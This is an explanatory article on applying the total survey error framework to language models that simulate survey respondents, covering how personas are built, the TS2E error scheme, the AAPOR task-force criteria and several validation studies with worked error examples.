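# Total Survey Error Applied to Language Models That Simulate Human Respondents

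## How survey error is counted, and how a model is made to answer a survey

In a simulated survey, researchers give a questionnaire to a language model instead of to people. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues. The researchers put a description of a person, called a persona, in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of personas. Then they tabulate the answers as they would ordinary poll responses. The model answering under a persona is a simulated respondent (many sources say "synthetic respondent"), and a set of simulated respondents meant to stand for a human sample is a silicon sample. Political scientists released the founding study in 2022, and within a few years companies were selling the method to market researchers.

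How far such answers can stand in for those of real people is a question about survey error, which survey methodologists have studied for most of a century. They use the term total survey error for the full difference between a survey's estimate and the true value in the target population, the real people they want to draw a conclusion about. *Total survey error* (Groves and Lyberg, 2010) treats this framework as the one that organises the whole field. Since 2025 researchers have adapted the framework to simulated surveys.

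### Two paths to a survey estimate

The framework began as a list of the errors that sampling theory left out. Jerzy Neyman published that theory from 1934 onward. It showed that a researcher who picks people at random with known probabilities can calculate how far the sample is likely to stray from the population. But Neyman's results held only if every other kind of error was very small. According to Lyberg (2019), statisticians doubted this very early but put their doubts aside because probability sampling itself still needed promoting. Work on the other errors started in the 1940s, and a 1989 book by the survey methodologist Robert Groves gathered them under one heading.

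*The total survey error framework*, a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, illustrates the two basic kinds of survey error with a survey about online privacy among adults in France. The researcher has to infer what the respondents think from their answers, and what French adults think from what the respondents think. Errors in the first inference are measurement errors, and errors in the second are representation errors.

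Representation errors arise at four points between the target population and the final table. The online course chapter *Total Survey Error framework* illustrates three of them with a firm whose ten employees earn 1,475 on average. The researcher works from an outdated staff list, which includes two people who have left and omits two who have joined, and the average on that list is 1,515. The difference of 40 is coverage error, and it would remain even if the researcher interviewed everybody on the list. Sampling error arises when the researcher draws only eight of the ten names, because the average depends on which of the 45 possible samples is drawn. One sample averages 1,506, which is 9 below the list's average. If the best-paid person in that sample declined to answer, the average of the remaining seven would drop to 1,407 because of nonresponse error.

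The fourth is adjustment error. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known facts about the population. The sample of eight has five women and three men, while the firm has equal numbers, so the researcher weights the men up. The estimate moves from 1,506 to 1,512, which is closer to the average on the list but further from the average of the real staff. Weighting corrected the balance of men and women but could not correct the faulty list.

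The measurement path in *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) runs from the concept to the recorded number. The first error on this path is one of validity, where the question does not capture the concept. For example, a researcher who wants to know about trust in government but asks about the current president will measure something else. The second is response error, where the respondent understands the question as intended but gives a wrong answer because they forget something or want to look good. Survey methodologists confusingly call this "measurement error" too, so Sen and colleagues renamed it. *Data Quality*, a teaching video from Britain's National Centre for Research Methods (NCRM), gives the example of someone who reports four trips abroad and forgets a day in Amsterdam. The third is processing error, which arises when staff clean the data or turn written answers into codes.

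Reducing one of these errors can increase another. A survey team that keeps contacting reluctant people reduces nonresponse, but NCRM points out that people who never wanted to take part tend to answer carelessly, which increases measurement error. This is why Groves and Lyberg see the framework's lasting value at the design stage, when a team decides how much of a fixed budget to spend on reducing each error. Estimating every component is expensive, and most surveys never do it.

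### Bias, variance and the error of real polls

Any of these errors can take two forms. *Bit by Bit* asks the reader to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth. Variance is how much the estimates scatter around their own average. The usual single measure of total error combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

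A poll of 1,000 people on a question that splits the public about evenly has a standard error from chance alone of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives the usual margin of about ±3 points. If the poll also overstates one side by 3 points because that side's supporters are more willing to answer the phone, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is about 2.5. The root mean squared error is the square root of their sum, 11.5, or about 3.4 points. The stated margin then contains the truth only about half the time, instead of the intended 95%.

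A bigger sample barely reduces the total error. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error falls to 0.5, but the root mean squared error falls only to about 3.0. The margin of error shrinks to ±1, so the interval almost always misses the true value. Another 10,000 simulated respondents cost very little, so a researcher can bring the variance close to zero and report a tiny margin of error while a bias of unknown size remains.

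Researchers can't compute the mean squared error of most surveys because they don't know the true value, but for pre-election polls the election results provide it. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level election campaigns between 1998 and 2014 with the election results. The root mean squared error was about 3.5 percentage points.

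People often summarise this finding as "polls miss by twice their stated margin", which is wrong. A typical poll of 800 people states a margin of ±3.5 points, and that margin implies a root mean squared error of about 1.8. The real error was twice 1.8, so about as large as the margin itself. It also varied by office:

| Election | Root mean squared error | Expected from random sampling alone | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average size of bias |
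|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President (by state) | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

Polls of a given election share the bias in the last column. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so their polls err in the same direction, and averaging many polls does not remove the shared bias. Silicon samples have a similar weakness if their simulated respondents all come from one model.

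The factor of two is a limited rule of thumb. It comes from election polls, where pollsters must also guess turnout but perhaps ask an easier question than most attitude surveys do. The split between bias and variance also depends partly on modelling choices. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues counted differences between polling firms as variance, but another analyst could have counted them as bias. Andrew Gelman is one of the study's four authors. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on his statistics blog, a reader objected that bias does not depend on sample size, and that small, careful probability samples often beat huge samples of volunteers. Gelman agreed that the factor was a convenient summary of one set of results but a poor general principle. Another commenter described newer work on 6,375 polls from 318 Senate elections between 1990 and 2022, in which errors became smaller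 but also more uniform over time.

Government records can supply the true answers to survey questions about facts. In *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026) linked such records to the US survey behind the official income and poverty statistics and measured every component of error for eighteen variables on income and benefits. The bias was above 40 percent for nearly half of the variables. Most of the bias came from respondents who failed to report a benefit they had received. Nonresponse, which gets most of the attention, contributed less.

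Researchers usually check simulated answers against a benchmark survey of real people, which has errors of its own. A silicon sample that matched this US survey perfectly would also miss the same benefits. Benchmarks for attitudes are even harder to check, because no record exists of what people really think.

### The steps of a simulated survey

A study from November 2026, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions* (2026), gives a good idea of current practice. The team wanted to know whether simulation could predict how new questions would perform in the Baltimore Area Survey, a yearly survey of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County. It registered its predictions on July 8, 2026, before the new wave went into the field, so nobody could adjust the simulation to fit the human answers. Most simulated surveys go through the same steps:

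1. Choose the personas. The simplest way is to copy real people. The Baltimore team created one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 wave. Other researchers draw invented profiles from census tables.
2. Write the prompt. It contains the persona and an instruction to answer as that person. A persona can be a line with age, sex and country, or it can be long: the Baltimore prompts held a detailed demographic profile plus the person's earlier answers, from a questionnaire of 258 questions.
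3. Put the question, normally with the wording and answer options that human respondents see.
4. Elicit an answer. The team has to pick a model, a way of answering and a temperature, which is a setting for how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Baltimore used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at a low temperature of 0.3, with one prompt per simulated respondent. Other teams ask the same thing many times and combine the results; *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) makes the rule for combining them a formal part of the design.
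5. Parse the output, which means turning whatever text came back into a code that fits the answer scale.
6. Weight and tabulate. From here on the work is the same as with human data. The Baltimore team applied the survey's own weights and estimated differences between groups with a weighted regression.

An invented example of steps 2 and 3 might look like this:

> You are taking part in a survey. You are a 58-year-old woman living in a small town in Ohio. You finished high school, work part-time in a shop, go to church most weeks and usually vote Republican. Last year you said your household's finances had got worse. How much of the time do you trust your local government to do what is right? 1 = almost always, 2 = most of the time, 3 = some of the time, 4 = almost never. Reply with one number.

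If the model answers "3", a script stores a 3 in that persona's row. If it answers "somewhere between 2 and 3, depending on the issue", the researcher needs a rule for recording it, and the rule affects the result. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) lists the common solutions. Some researchers require a bare number or a fixed format. Others let the model write freely and then have the same or a similar model rate the text on the scale, which is circular. A newer method compares the free text with a reference statement for each point on the scale to find which it resembles most.

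Parsing rarely loses much data, but the losses may not be random. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness* (2026) simulated European survey answers and got 8,911 valid ones out of 9,000 scheduled. Of the rest, seventy were malformed, twelve failed for technical reasons, five left the question unanswered and two gave impossible values. No model refused. The four groups with the lowest rates of valid answers all came from DeepSeek simulating older people under one wording of the prompt. Because the study compares age groups, even small gaps there could bias its results.

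### The founding study

This line of work began in political science with *Out of One, Many* (2022). Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues proposed that a language model trained on the writing of many groups contains many slants, and that the right description of a person brings out the matching one. This challenged a common view that a model has one fixed slant, which engineers should remove. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those in real groups of people.

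"Out of One, Many" sets four tests for algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which a model reproduces the patterns of attitudes found in human subgroups. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. They should be able to infer the persona's background from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the persona in form and content. The relationships among answers, such as that between church attendance and vote, should match those in human data.

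The model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which at that time only continued the text it was given. The team therefore wrote each persona as a short first-person backstory, based on a real respondent's survey answers, for the model to continue. In the first of three studies, the model listed words describing Democrats and Republicans, and human judges compared its lists with lists written by people. The judges thought people had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the model's. The team reported that this study cost $29.

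The second study is the one people usually cite. Its backstories came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, for 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each gave details such as race, sex, age, ideology, party and church attendance and ended with an unfinished sentence about the person's vote. The researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name. The simulated Republican share was 39.1 percent in 2012, against 40.4 percent among the human respondents; 43.2 against 47.7 in 2016; and 47.2 against 41.2 in 2020, an election later than the model's training text. For individuals, the correlation between simulated and reported vote was between 0.90 and 0.94. (This was a tetrachoric correlation, a kind for yes-or-no variables that usually comes out higher than the ordinary one.)

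The third study tested whether the model reproduced the associations between people's answers to different questions. The model filled in one answer at a time from a respondent's other answers in the 2016 survey, and the resulting associations were close to the human ones.

These numbers are impressive for a model of that age, but they seem to me easy to overinterpret. The backstories included party and ideology, which in the United States nearly determine a person's vote, so a simple table of votes by party would also have scored well. The fit was weak for pure independents, who lean to neither party, as one would expect if party accounted for most of the accuracy elsewhere. The overall Republican share was too low in 2012 and 2016 and 6 points too high in 2020. With thousands of simulated respondents, very little of that error can be sampling error on the model's side, and correcting the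 2020 figure using the 2016 miss would have made it worse. Later studies with other questions and newer models had much more trouble reproducing the variety within groups.

### Why researchers want simulated respondents

The appeal of simulating respondents with a language model is mostly practical. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, list the selling points as answers within minutes, a fraction of the cost of fieldwork, and access to groups that are hard or expensive to reach. Meanwhile, human surveys have become harder to run. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues cite a fall in average US response rates from 36 percent in 1998 to 9 percent in 2012, so a pollster had to contact about four times as many people to get the same number of interviews.

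This is a strong argument about cost but a weaker one about accuracy. The bias in election polls showed no consistent trend while response rates collapsed, probably in part because pollsters got better at weighting. In the income survey that Meyer and colleagues examined, the larger error came from people who did answer. Simulated respondents nearly always answer, which removes the problem of refusals, but they also replace the human act of answering, where that larger error arose, with a process whose errors researchers have only recently begun to measure.

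## Which survey errors carry over to a simulated survey

Replacing people with simulated respondents removes some familiar survey problems and introduces new ones. In a workshop paper, von der Heyde (2025) listed three roles a language model can have in survey research (assistant, interviewer and respondent) and warned that the model's training and architecture, as well as the researcher's design choices, can damage the data. In 2026, von der Heyde and five colleagues published *Total Simulated Survey Error* (TS2E), a scheme for classifying such errors.

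### TS2E and the 2024 US vote

TS2E adapts total survey error to the life cycle of a simulated survey. Suchecki and Florès describe it as a diagnostic tool that attributes each error to the design stage where it arose. In their review of the statistical methods, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) add that TS2E traces both representation error and measurement error through the whole process.

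Researchers need to know the stage at which an error arose because different mistakes can skew an estimate in the same way. Suppose a silicon sample underestimates a candidate's support by eight points. The personas may include too few of the candidate's supporters, the model may answer wrongly for the right personas, or the script may discard hedged replies. Each problem needs a different fix, and the researcher can't identify the problem from the overall estimate alone.

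The TS2E paper tests the scheme on vote choice in the 2024 American National Election Studies, a later wave of the survey used to build the founding study's backstories. Including attitudes such as party identification and ideology in the persona had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance.

That result is plausible, but it probably doesn't generalize far because the persona already contained the voter's party. The founding study's fit was easy to overrate for the same reason. Hou and Wang point out that including party changes the task, since a pollster who has only census data on age, sex and region can't put it in the persona, and that accuracy measured on personas with party is therefore a poor guide to how well that pollster will do.

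Personas built on demographics look much weaker. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) tested two open-weight models on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, using US data from the World Values Survey. Adding a persona with several attributes brought no clear overall improvement and in many cases made the answers significantly worse. Results on most questions hardly changed, but they got worse on a small set of questions and for underrepresented groups. A researcher who checked only the overall score would have missed this.

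### The classical errors, one by one

Hou and Wang separate a simulated survey into two parts: the mix of personas, and the answers the model gives for each persona. The two parts correspond to the two paths of the classical framework, and simple algebra splits the error of an average between them. For each group *x*, let *p* be its share of the target population, *q* its share of the personas, *μ* the average answer of the real people in it and *m* the model's average answer for it. Then

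estimate − truth = Σ (q − p) μ + Σ q (m − μ)

where the first sum is representation error and the second is measurement error.

In an invented population that is half young and half old, 60 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old favour some policy, so true support is 50 percent. The persona file contains 60 percent young people, which adds 2 points. The model gives 55 percent for the young and 45 percent for the old, which takes off 1 point. The resulting estimate of 51 percent looks accurate, although the model has halved the gap between young and old.

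The table below lists the classical errors, then the new ones. The correspondences draw on several studies and are not TS2E's own list, and the examples are illustrations.

| Classical error | Counterpart in a simulated survey | Example | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The source of the personas leaves out part of the target population | Personas from an old census table include no recent immigrants | Carries over |
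| Sampling | Chance in which personas the researcher draws, and chance in the model's choice of words | Two runs with the same personas give 41 and 42 percent | Changes meaning |
| Nonresponse to the whole survey | None in the model, but copied personas inherit it | People who declined the human survey have no persona | Changes meaning |
| Nonresponse to one question | Output that the script cannot read | The model writes a sentence where the script expects a number | Changes meaning |
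| Adjustment | Weights on the personas | Weights correct the share of men but not the model's wrong answers for men | Carries over |
| Validity | The same | A question about the president stands in for trust in government | Carries over |
| Response error | The model's answers for a kind of person differ from those people's answers | Reversing the answer options changes the result | Changes meaning |
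| Interviewer effects | None | No interviewer's age, sex or manner can sway the answer | Vanishes |
| Processing | The elicitation method and the rule for coding the output | Forced choice and free text give different totals | Changes meaning |
| (none) | The choice of what to put in the persona | The persona gives age and region but no party | New |
| (none) | Training text that contains the answers | The model has processed the published results of the same survey | New |
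| (none) | Silent model updates | The provider changes the model between the pilot and the main run | New |

Sampling error changes the most. More calls to a model bring the estimate closer to the model's average answer, but Hou and Wang stress that they don't change the gap between that average and the human average.

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three samples of people from the online panel Prolific. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog's account of the study, reports that the simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own results over time, but not equally good at reproducing the people's answers. A client who asks for a second run as a check will therefore often get a reassuring match that doesn't show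 whether the results are biased.

Nonresponse almost disappears from a simulated survey's data file. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and put 15 questions to each. The human participants had answered "don't know", refused or given no answer in 2,366 of 210,000 cases. The parsing script failed on 18 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and one from GPT-5-mini.

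Practically every simulated respondent answers every question, which is convenient but loses the information that missing answers can provide. Human nonresponse was about 2.4 percent on the impact of immigration and close to 0.1 percent on interest in politics, so missing answers show where people are unsure of their view or unwilling to give it. People who declined the survey are still absent from the simulated one, because the personas came from people who had agreed to an interview.

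Response error also occurs in simulated surveys, but its causes are different. Survey methodologists usually explain it by the steps people take to answer: they understand the question, search their memory, form a judgement and fit it to one of the options. A simulated respondent has no real experiences to forget, but it has other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the layout of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from a large US census survey to 43 models and found that the order and labels of the options influenced the answers.

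Processing error is often a clerical matter in human surveys, but in simulated surveys it depends on a central design decision, how to get a closed answer out of the model. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods, using ten open-weight models, four surveys of political attitudes and 32 million simulated responses. The choice of method significantly changed how well the simulated answers matched those of both individuals and subgroups. Methods that restrict the model to the permitted options did best overall.

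Of the new errors, leaked answers matter most for forecasting. Silent model updates are easier to check for. When Suchecki and Florès ran GPT-5-mini a second time on 1,000 of their personas, 69.9 percent of the answers were identical. In a separate test, repeated calls had given the same answer 70.5 percent of the time, so the model had apparently not changed. Any team that uses a commercial model over several weeks can rerun a few hundred old prompts in the same way. Hou and Wang recommend recording the exact model release beforehand, along with the wording, option order, language, parsing rule and treatment of refusals.

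### What pollsters' own association asks for

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US survey researchers, commissioned a task force on the use of AI in surveys. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), covers every use, from drafting questions to summarising results. David Rothschild, one of the task force's two chairs, also co-wrote the study of 4,221 election polls. Like TS2E, the task force holds that total survey error still applies, but that researchers must adapt it to systems that are opaque, give different answers to the same input and change without notice.

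The report ranks uses of AI by risk and puts data collection, which includes simulated respondents, at the high end. Rothschild and colleagues see particularly serious risks to validity and disclosure when researchers use simulated answers for more than clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploratory checks. They consider drafting questions with a model much safer because an expert normally reviews the draft before anyone uses it.

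The task force proposes four criteria for any use of a language model. Validity is whether the model is doing the intended task at all, and performance is how well it does it. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the prompt, the input or the model changes, and reliability is how consistent the output is when they stay the same. A silicon sample can easily be reliable and fail the other three criteria, as the study of meat alternatives suggests. The task force also warns against assuming that good performance in one use will carry over to another, or that past performance will last.

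It requires disclosure of what the AI did, how many human respondents there were, and what validation and human oversight took place. The number of human respondents is useful because a poll that consists only of simulated respondents would have to report zero.

### Valid for which use

TS2E helps a researcher find where an error arose. It is a separate matter whether the error is small enough for the job. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, divide validity according to what the researcher wants to do with the data:

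- Predictive validity means that each simulated answer is close to the answer of the person behind the persona. Someone who wants to fill in missing answers needs this.
- Distributional validity means that the answers as a whole have the right average, spread and shape. Someone who wants to describe how opinion divides needs this.
- Substantive validity means that relationships survive, such as differences between age groups or countries. Someone who compares groups or runs regressions needs this.

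They refuse to merge the three into one score, because any weights would be arbitrary.

Their test case is Special Eurobarometer 554, a survey of the 27 EU countries on AI and work from April and May 2024. They kept respondents aged 18 to 65 who had not retired, and the personas included country, age, education, job, exposure to AI at work, political interest and trust in institutions. The outcomes were three averages on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher means more favourable to AI. "General" covers broad views of AI and digital technology, "Effects" covers its perceived consequences for working life, and "Use" covers specific applications such as recruitment, monitoring staff and automated dismissal. After excluding people with incomplete data, they had 10,935 respondents for General and 12,583 for Effects and Use.

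Four language models from different companies answered for these people, with one request per person covering the whole questionnaire. For comparison, the researchers trained conventional prediction methods on the real answers and had them predict the answers of people not in the training data. The best of these methods was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The table gives General first and Use second.

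| Source | Mean squared error per person | Correlation with the person's answer | Bias of the average | Spread (human = 1) | Correlation of country averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.246 / 0.302 | 0.52 / 0.54 | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.55 | not comparable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.292 / 0.437 | 0.40 / 0.36 | +0.07 / −0.26 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.70 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.364 / 0.525 | 0.38 / 0.37 | −0.02 / −0.27 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.19 |
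| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.335 / 0.499 | 0.39 / 0.36 | −0.01 / −0.33 | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.73 / 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.627 / 0.895 | 0.37 / 0.29 | −0.18 / −0.69 | 1.33 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.19 |

The random forest predicts individual answers most accurately throughout, as expected, since it learned from real answers. A cruder but more revealing baseline is to assign everyone the human average. Its mean squared error equals the variance of the human answers, which I calculate from the published figures as about 0.34 for General, 0.36 for Effects and 0.43 for Use. Claude's error is lower than this on General and Effects (0.332 on Effects), Gemini's is roughly equal on General, and no model does better than the baseline on Use. The comparison is a little harsh because a researcher with no human data wouldn't know the average, though one filling gaps in an existing survey would.

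Error per person is also a misleading target for a lifelike sample. The best guess for each person is the average answer of similar people, and such guesses cluster near the middle, which is why the random forest's spread is only half the human one. A perfect simulated respondent would draw at random from the answers of similar people. This would keep the full spread but roughly double the squared error of the best guess, to about 0.49 on General, because both the real person and the simulated one deviate from the group average. Claude's error of 0.292 is lower than a perfect simulation's, partly because its answers vary about half as much as people's do. No sample can be best on both predictive and distributional validity, which seems to be the strongest reason to decide how a sample will be used before choosing the measure.

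GPT-4.1 mini came closest on several measures of the distribution for General and Effects. On Use, all four models were too negative, by 0.26 to 0.69 points. The sampling error of the average is roughly 0.006 for a sample of this size, so the choice of model moved the result by more than seventy times that amount. This may be another form of interviewer effect, but one that can sway every interview instead of only those a particular interviewer conducts.

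D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because of the results on relationships. For General and Effects, the models put age and education groups in almost the right order, with correlations mostly above 0.98. High correlations are easy to get with so few groups, though, and the models often got the sizes of the differences wrong. On General, Grok's differences between education groups were 3.4 times as large as the real ones. On Use, every model shrank the differences between age groups to about half their real size or a little more, and exaggerated those between education groups.

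The researchers also measured how much each personal characteristic helps predict the answers by dropping one at a time from a regression and recording how much worse it predicted. They did this first with the human answers and then with the simulated ones. Every silicon sample shared at least seven of its ten most important characteristics with the human data, and trust in EU institutions was prominent in both. But exposure to AI at work was the most important characteristic for predicting Use among real people and ranked fourth in Claude's answers.

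So a researcher could have used these samples to guess which groups are warmer towards AI in general, but an estimate of how many Europeans accept automated dismissal would have been badly off. The evidence comes from one survey, with models the team chose partly for cost and speed, and newer or larger models may do better. Changing the temperature made little difference for the three models the team tested this on.

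### The objection that a model is not a respondent

Total survey error was developed on the assumptions that researchers select people at random and that each selected person has something to report, and a language model meets neither. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised this problem early. They noted that survey designers have worked hard to get faithful answers from people, but that nobody knows whether the premises behind that work hold for a model.

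Suchecki and Florès have data that test whether simulated answers are at least like random draws from the people who fit each persona. If they were, deleting a few lines from every persona would not change the overall spread of the answers. Each persona would describe a broader group, so the answers drawn for it would vary more, exactly offsetting the smaller differences between personas.

Suchecki and Florès removed the three persona attributes that most affected GPT-5-mini's answers to each of their 15 questions. With full personas, the variance of the answers was 61 percent of the human variance, which is already too low. Without those attributes it fell to 43 percent, and the most common answer became even more common.

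The researchers conclude that the model resembles a judge more than a respondent. In psychological studies of judgement, people estimate something they can't observe, such as a stranger's income, from a few imperfect cues. In an earlier run, when the researchers withheld the strongest cue for a question, the next strongest took its place in 13 of 15 cases. The models' answers also fit a judge's estimates, correlating at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile. Real people's answers correlated with that average at only 0.44. The models' correlations with the answers of the particular person behind the persona were 0.28 and 0.26.

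Human respondents differ less from language models than the objection assumes. Suchecki and Florès cite a 1992 model by the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, in which people average over whatever considerations come to mind when the interviewer asks. If that model is right, many human respondents have no fixed opinion to report either, a problem survey methodologists have dealt with for decades.

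Total survey error describes the error of an estimate, whatever produced the estimate. Researchers have already applied the framework beyond interviews. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) applies it to censuses that governments compile from administrative registers, without asking anyone questions. The error there consists of people the register misses and people it places at the wrong address. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends the same idea to the grading of AI output by other models.

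This reply justifies using the scheme as a checklist, and nothing in the table above depends on the model having opinions. But the reply leaves three gaps.

The margin of error is the biggest thing that does not carry over to a simulated survey, because a silicon sample has no equivalent of the sampling error that Neyman's theory lets a pollster calculate. Variation between runs measures only how consistent the model is. Work on AI grading has the same limit, since it measures reliability, and checking whether the grades are correct requires outside evidence. For a simulated survey, that evidence is human answers. Hou and Wang accept a confidence interval for a human population only if there is some basis for estimating the model's own error.

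Individual error can be measured only when a persona is copied from a real participant, because the researcher can then compare the simulated answer with that participant's. A persona invented from census tables has no real counterpart, so a single answer can't be right or wrong, and only the group results can be checked. This matters little for a national average, but a good deal for companies that sell "digital twins" of individual customers.

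The scheme also doesn't show which direction the errors will go. Methodologists understand the causes of human errors reasonably well. For example, the unreported benefits that Meyer and colleagues found lower the totals, and an analyst can plan for that. Model errors are harder to predict. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2025 study by Boelaert and colleagues in which the models' bias on opinion questions was strong but changed direction unpredictably from topic to topic. The Eurobarometer results are somewhat similar. With the same personas and in the same request, Gemini was almost exactly right on Europeans' general view of AI but a third of a point too negative on their view of its use at work.

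## Errors in who is simulated

A simulated survey uses a file of personas in place of a pollster's list of people, and gaps in the file affect the result just as gaps in the list would. Researchers copy personas from the records of real respondents, draw them from official statistics, or ask a language model to write them. Each method leaves out or misrepresents different people.

### Where the personas come from

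The founding study and the Baltimore team both copied their personas from survey records. The main advantage of copying is that each persona has a combination of traits found in a real person. But the copies have the same gaps as the original survey, and researchers who drop incomplete records, as the Eurobarometer team did, also lose people who skipped questions.

Very large government surveys miss fewer people but record less about each one. *PERSONA* (2024) presents a set of personas for testing whether a model can serve people with differing preferences. The developers copied individual records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey because the bureau's published tables show little about how traits combine. The records contain nothing about personality or habits, so the team had to invent those details. The team found this hard to do by rule because the traits interact.

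Giving a model more information about each person improves its answers. Hou and Wang review a study of 1,052 US adults in which models that had only demographic information got 60.4 percent of held-out survey answers right. Adding interviews and other survey answers raised this to 72.8 percent. The people themselves gave the same answer twice 79.5 percent of the time. Demographics alone are a fairly weak guide to a person's opinions. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people with the same basic demographics had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, interviews exist only for people who agree to them, so richer personas probably come from a narrower group of people.

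Official statistics cover people who would never agree to an interview. But no published table gives age, sex, region, education, occupation and marital status all at once, so researchers must combine several tables and make assumptions about how these traits are related. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a public dataset of one million fictional Korean adults released in April 2026. A statistical model generated each person's traits, and a language model then wrote a description to match.

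Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, sorted these personas into 204 groups by sex, age band and province and compared each group's share of the personas with its share of Korea's population register. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the most by which any part of the population defined by those three traits can be over- or underrepresented. Against the April 2026 register, this maximum was 1.81 percentage points, roughly the margin of error of a random sample of 2,900 people, which is a good match for most purposes.

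How well the personas match the population depends on the date, because the persona file stays fixed while the population ages. The ceiling was only 0.75 points against the January 2025 register, but the register shifted by 1.60 points over the next fifteen months. By then, people aged 70 and over made up 16.3 percent of registered adults and 15.2 percent of the personas.

The ceiling also depends on who counts as the population. Against the 2024 census, it was 0.56 points for Korean nationals alone and 1.42 points when foreign residents, 1.9 million of them adults, were included. NVIDIA does not state which population its tables covered. A researcher who wants to describe everyone living in Korea therefore probably has a coverage problem.

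Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found much larger errors in combinations of traits that involve work. NVIDIA's documentation for the file states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently, with no interactions. Bae compared the resulting occupations with official labour statistics:

| Occupation group | Women among the personas | Women in official statistics |
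|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |

The overall numbers of men and women are almost exactly right, but the personas spread women too evenly across occupations. The size of this error depends partly on how one sorts the file's 2,120 job titles into groups. The link between sex and occupation is 58 percent as strong as the real one when Bae used an automatic sorting rule, and 71 to 73 percent as strong when Bae used titles checked by hand. Under both methods, women are too common among managers, craft workers and machine operators.

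The file's figures for military service are further off. Korean men have to serve, and Bae estimates that 26 to 29 percent of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. The share is 1.1 percent among male personas aged 19 to 25 and higher among those in their early thirties. A simulated survey about conscription that used this file would include hardly any conscripts.

When a model writes the personas, the researcher has no list of people to start from. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave several models a set of personality-test answers and asked them to invent people to match. The invented people were 28 to 32 years old on average and lived mostly in major US cities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women than men, while two Llama models produced more men. GPT-4o made 29 percent of its personas non-binary.

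An audit found that 10,138 personas written by ten models differed substantially from US Census figures on age, education and income. Most of the models also reused a small pool of popular names, although some came close to the real population's variety of names when they generated personas incrementally.

### Why correcting the mix can make an estimate worse

Pollsters would normally correct a faulty mix of people by weighting. To show what weighting does to simulated respondents, Hou and Wang give an example with two groups, which I'll call A and B:

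| Group | Share of the population | Share of the personas | Real people answering yes | Simulated respondents answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 70% | 80% |

In the population, 50 percent answer yes (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70). In the silicon sample, 52 percent do (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80). As in the earlier example of the young and the old, a small total error hides larger ones. In the same notation (*p* and *q* for a group's share of the population and of the personas, *μ* and *m* for its real and simulated answers):

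composition error = Σ (q − p) m = 0.2 × 40 − 0.2 × 80 = −8 points

response error = Σ p (m − μ) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = +10 points

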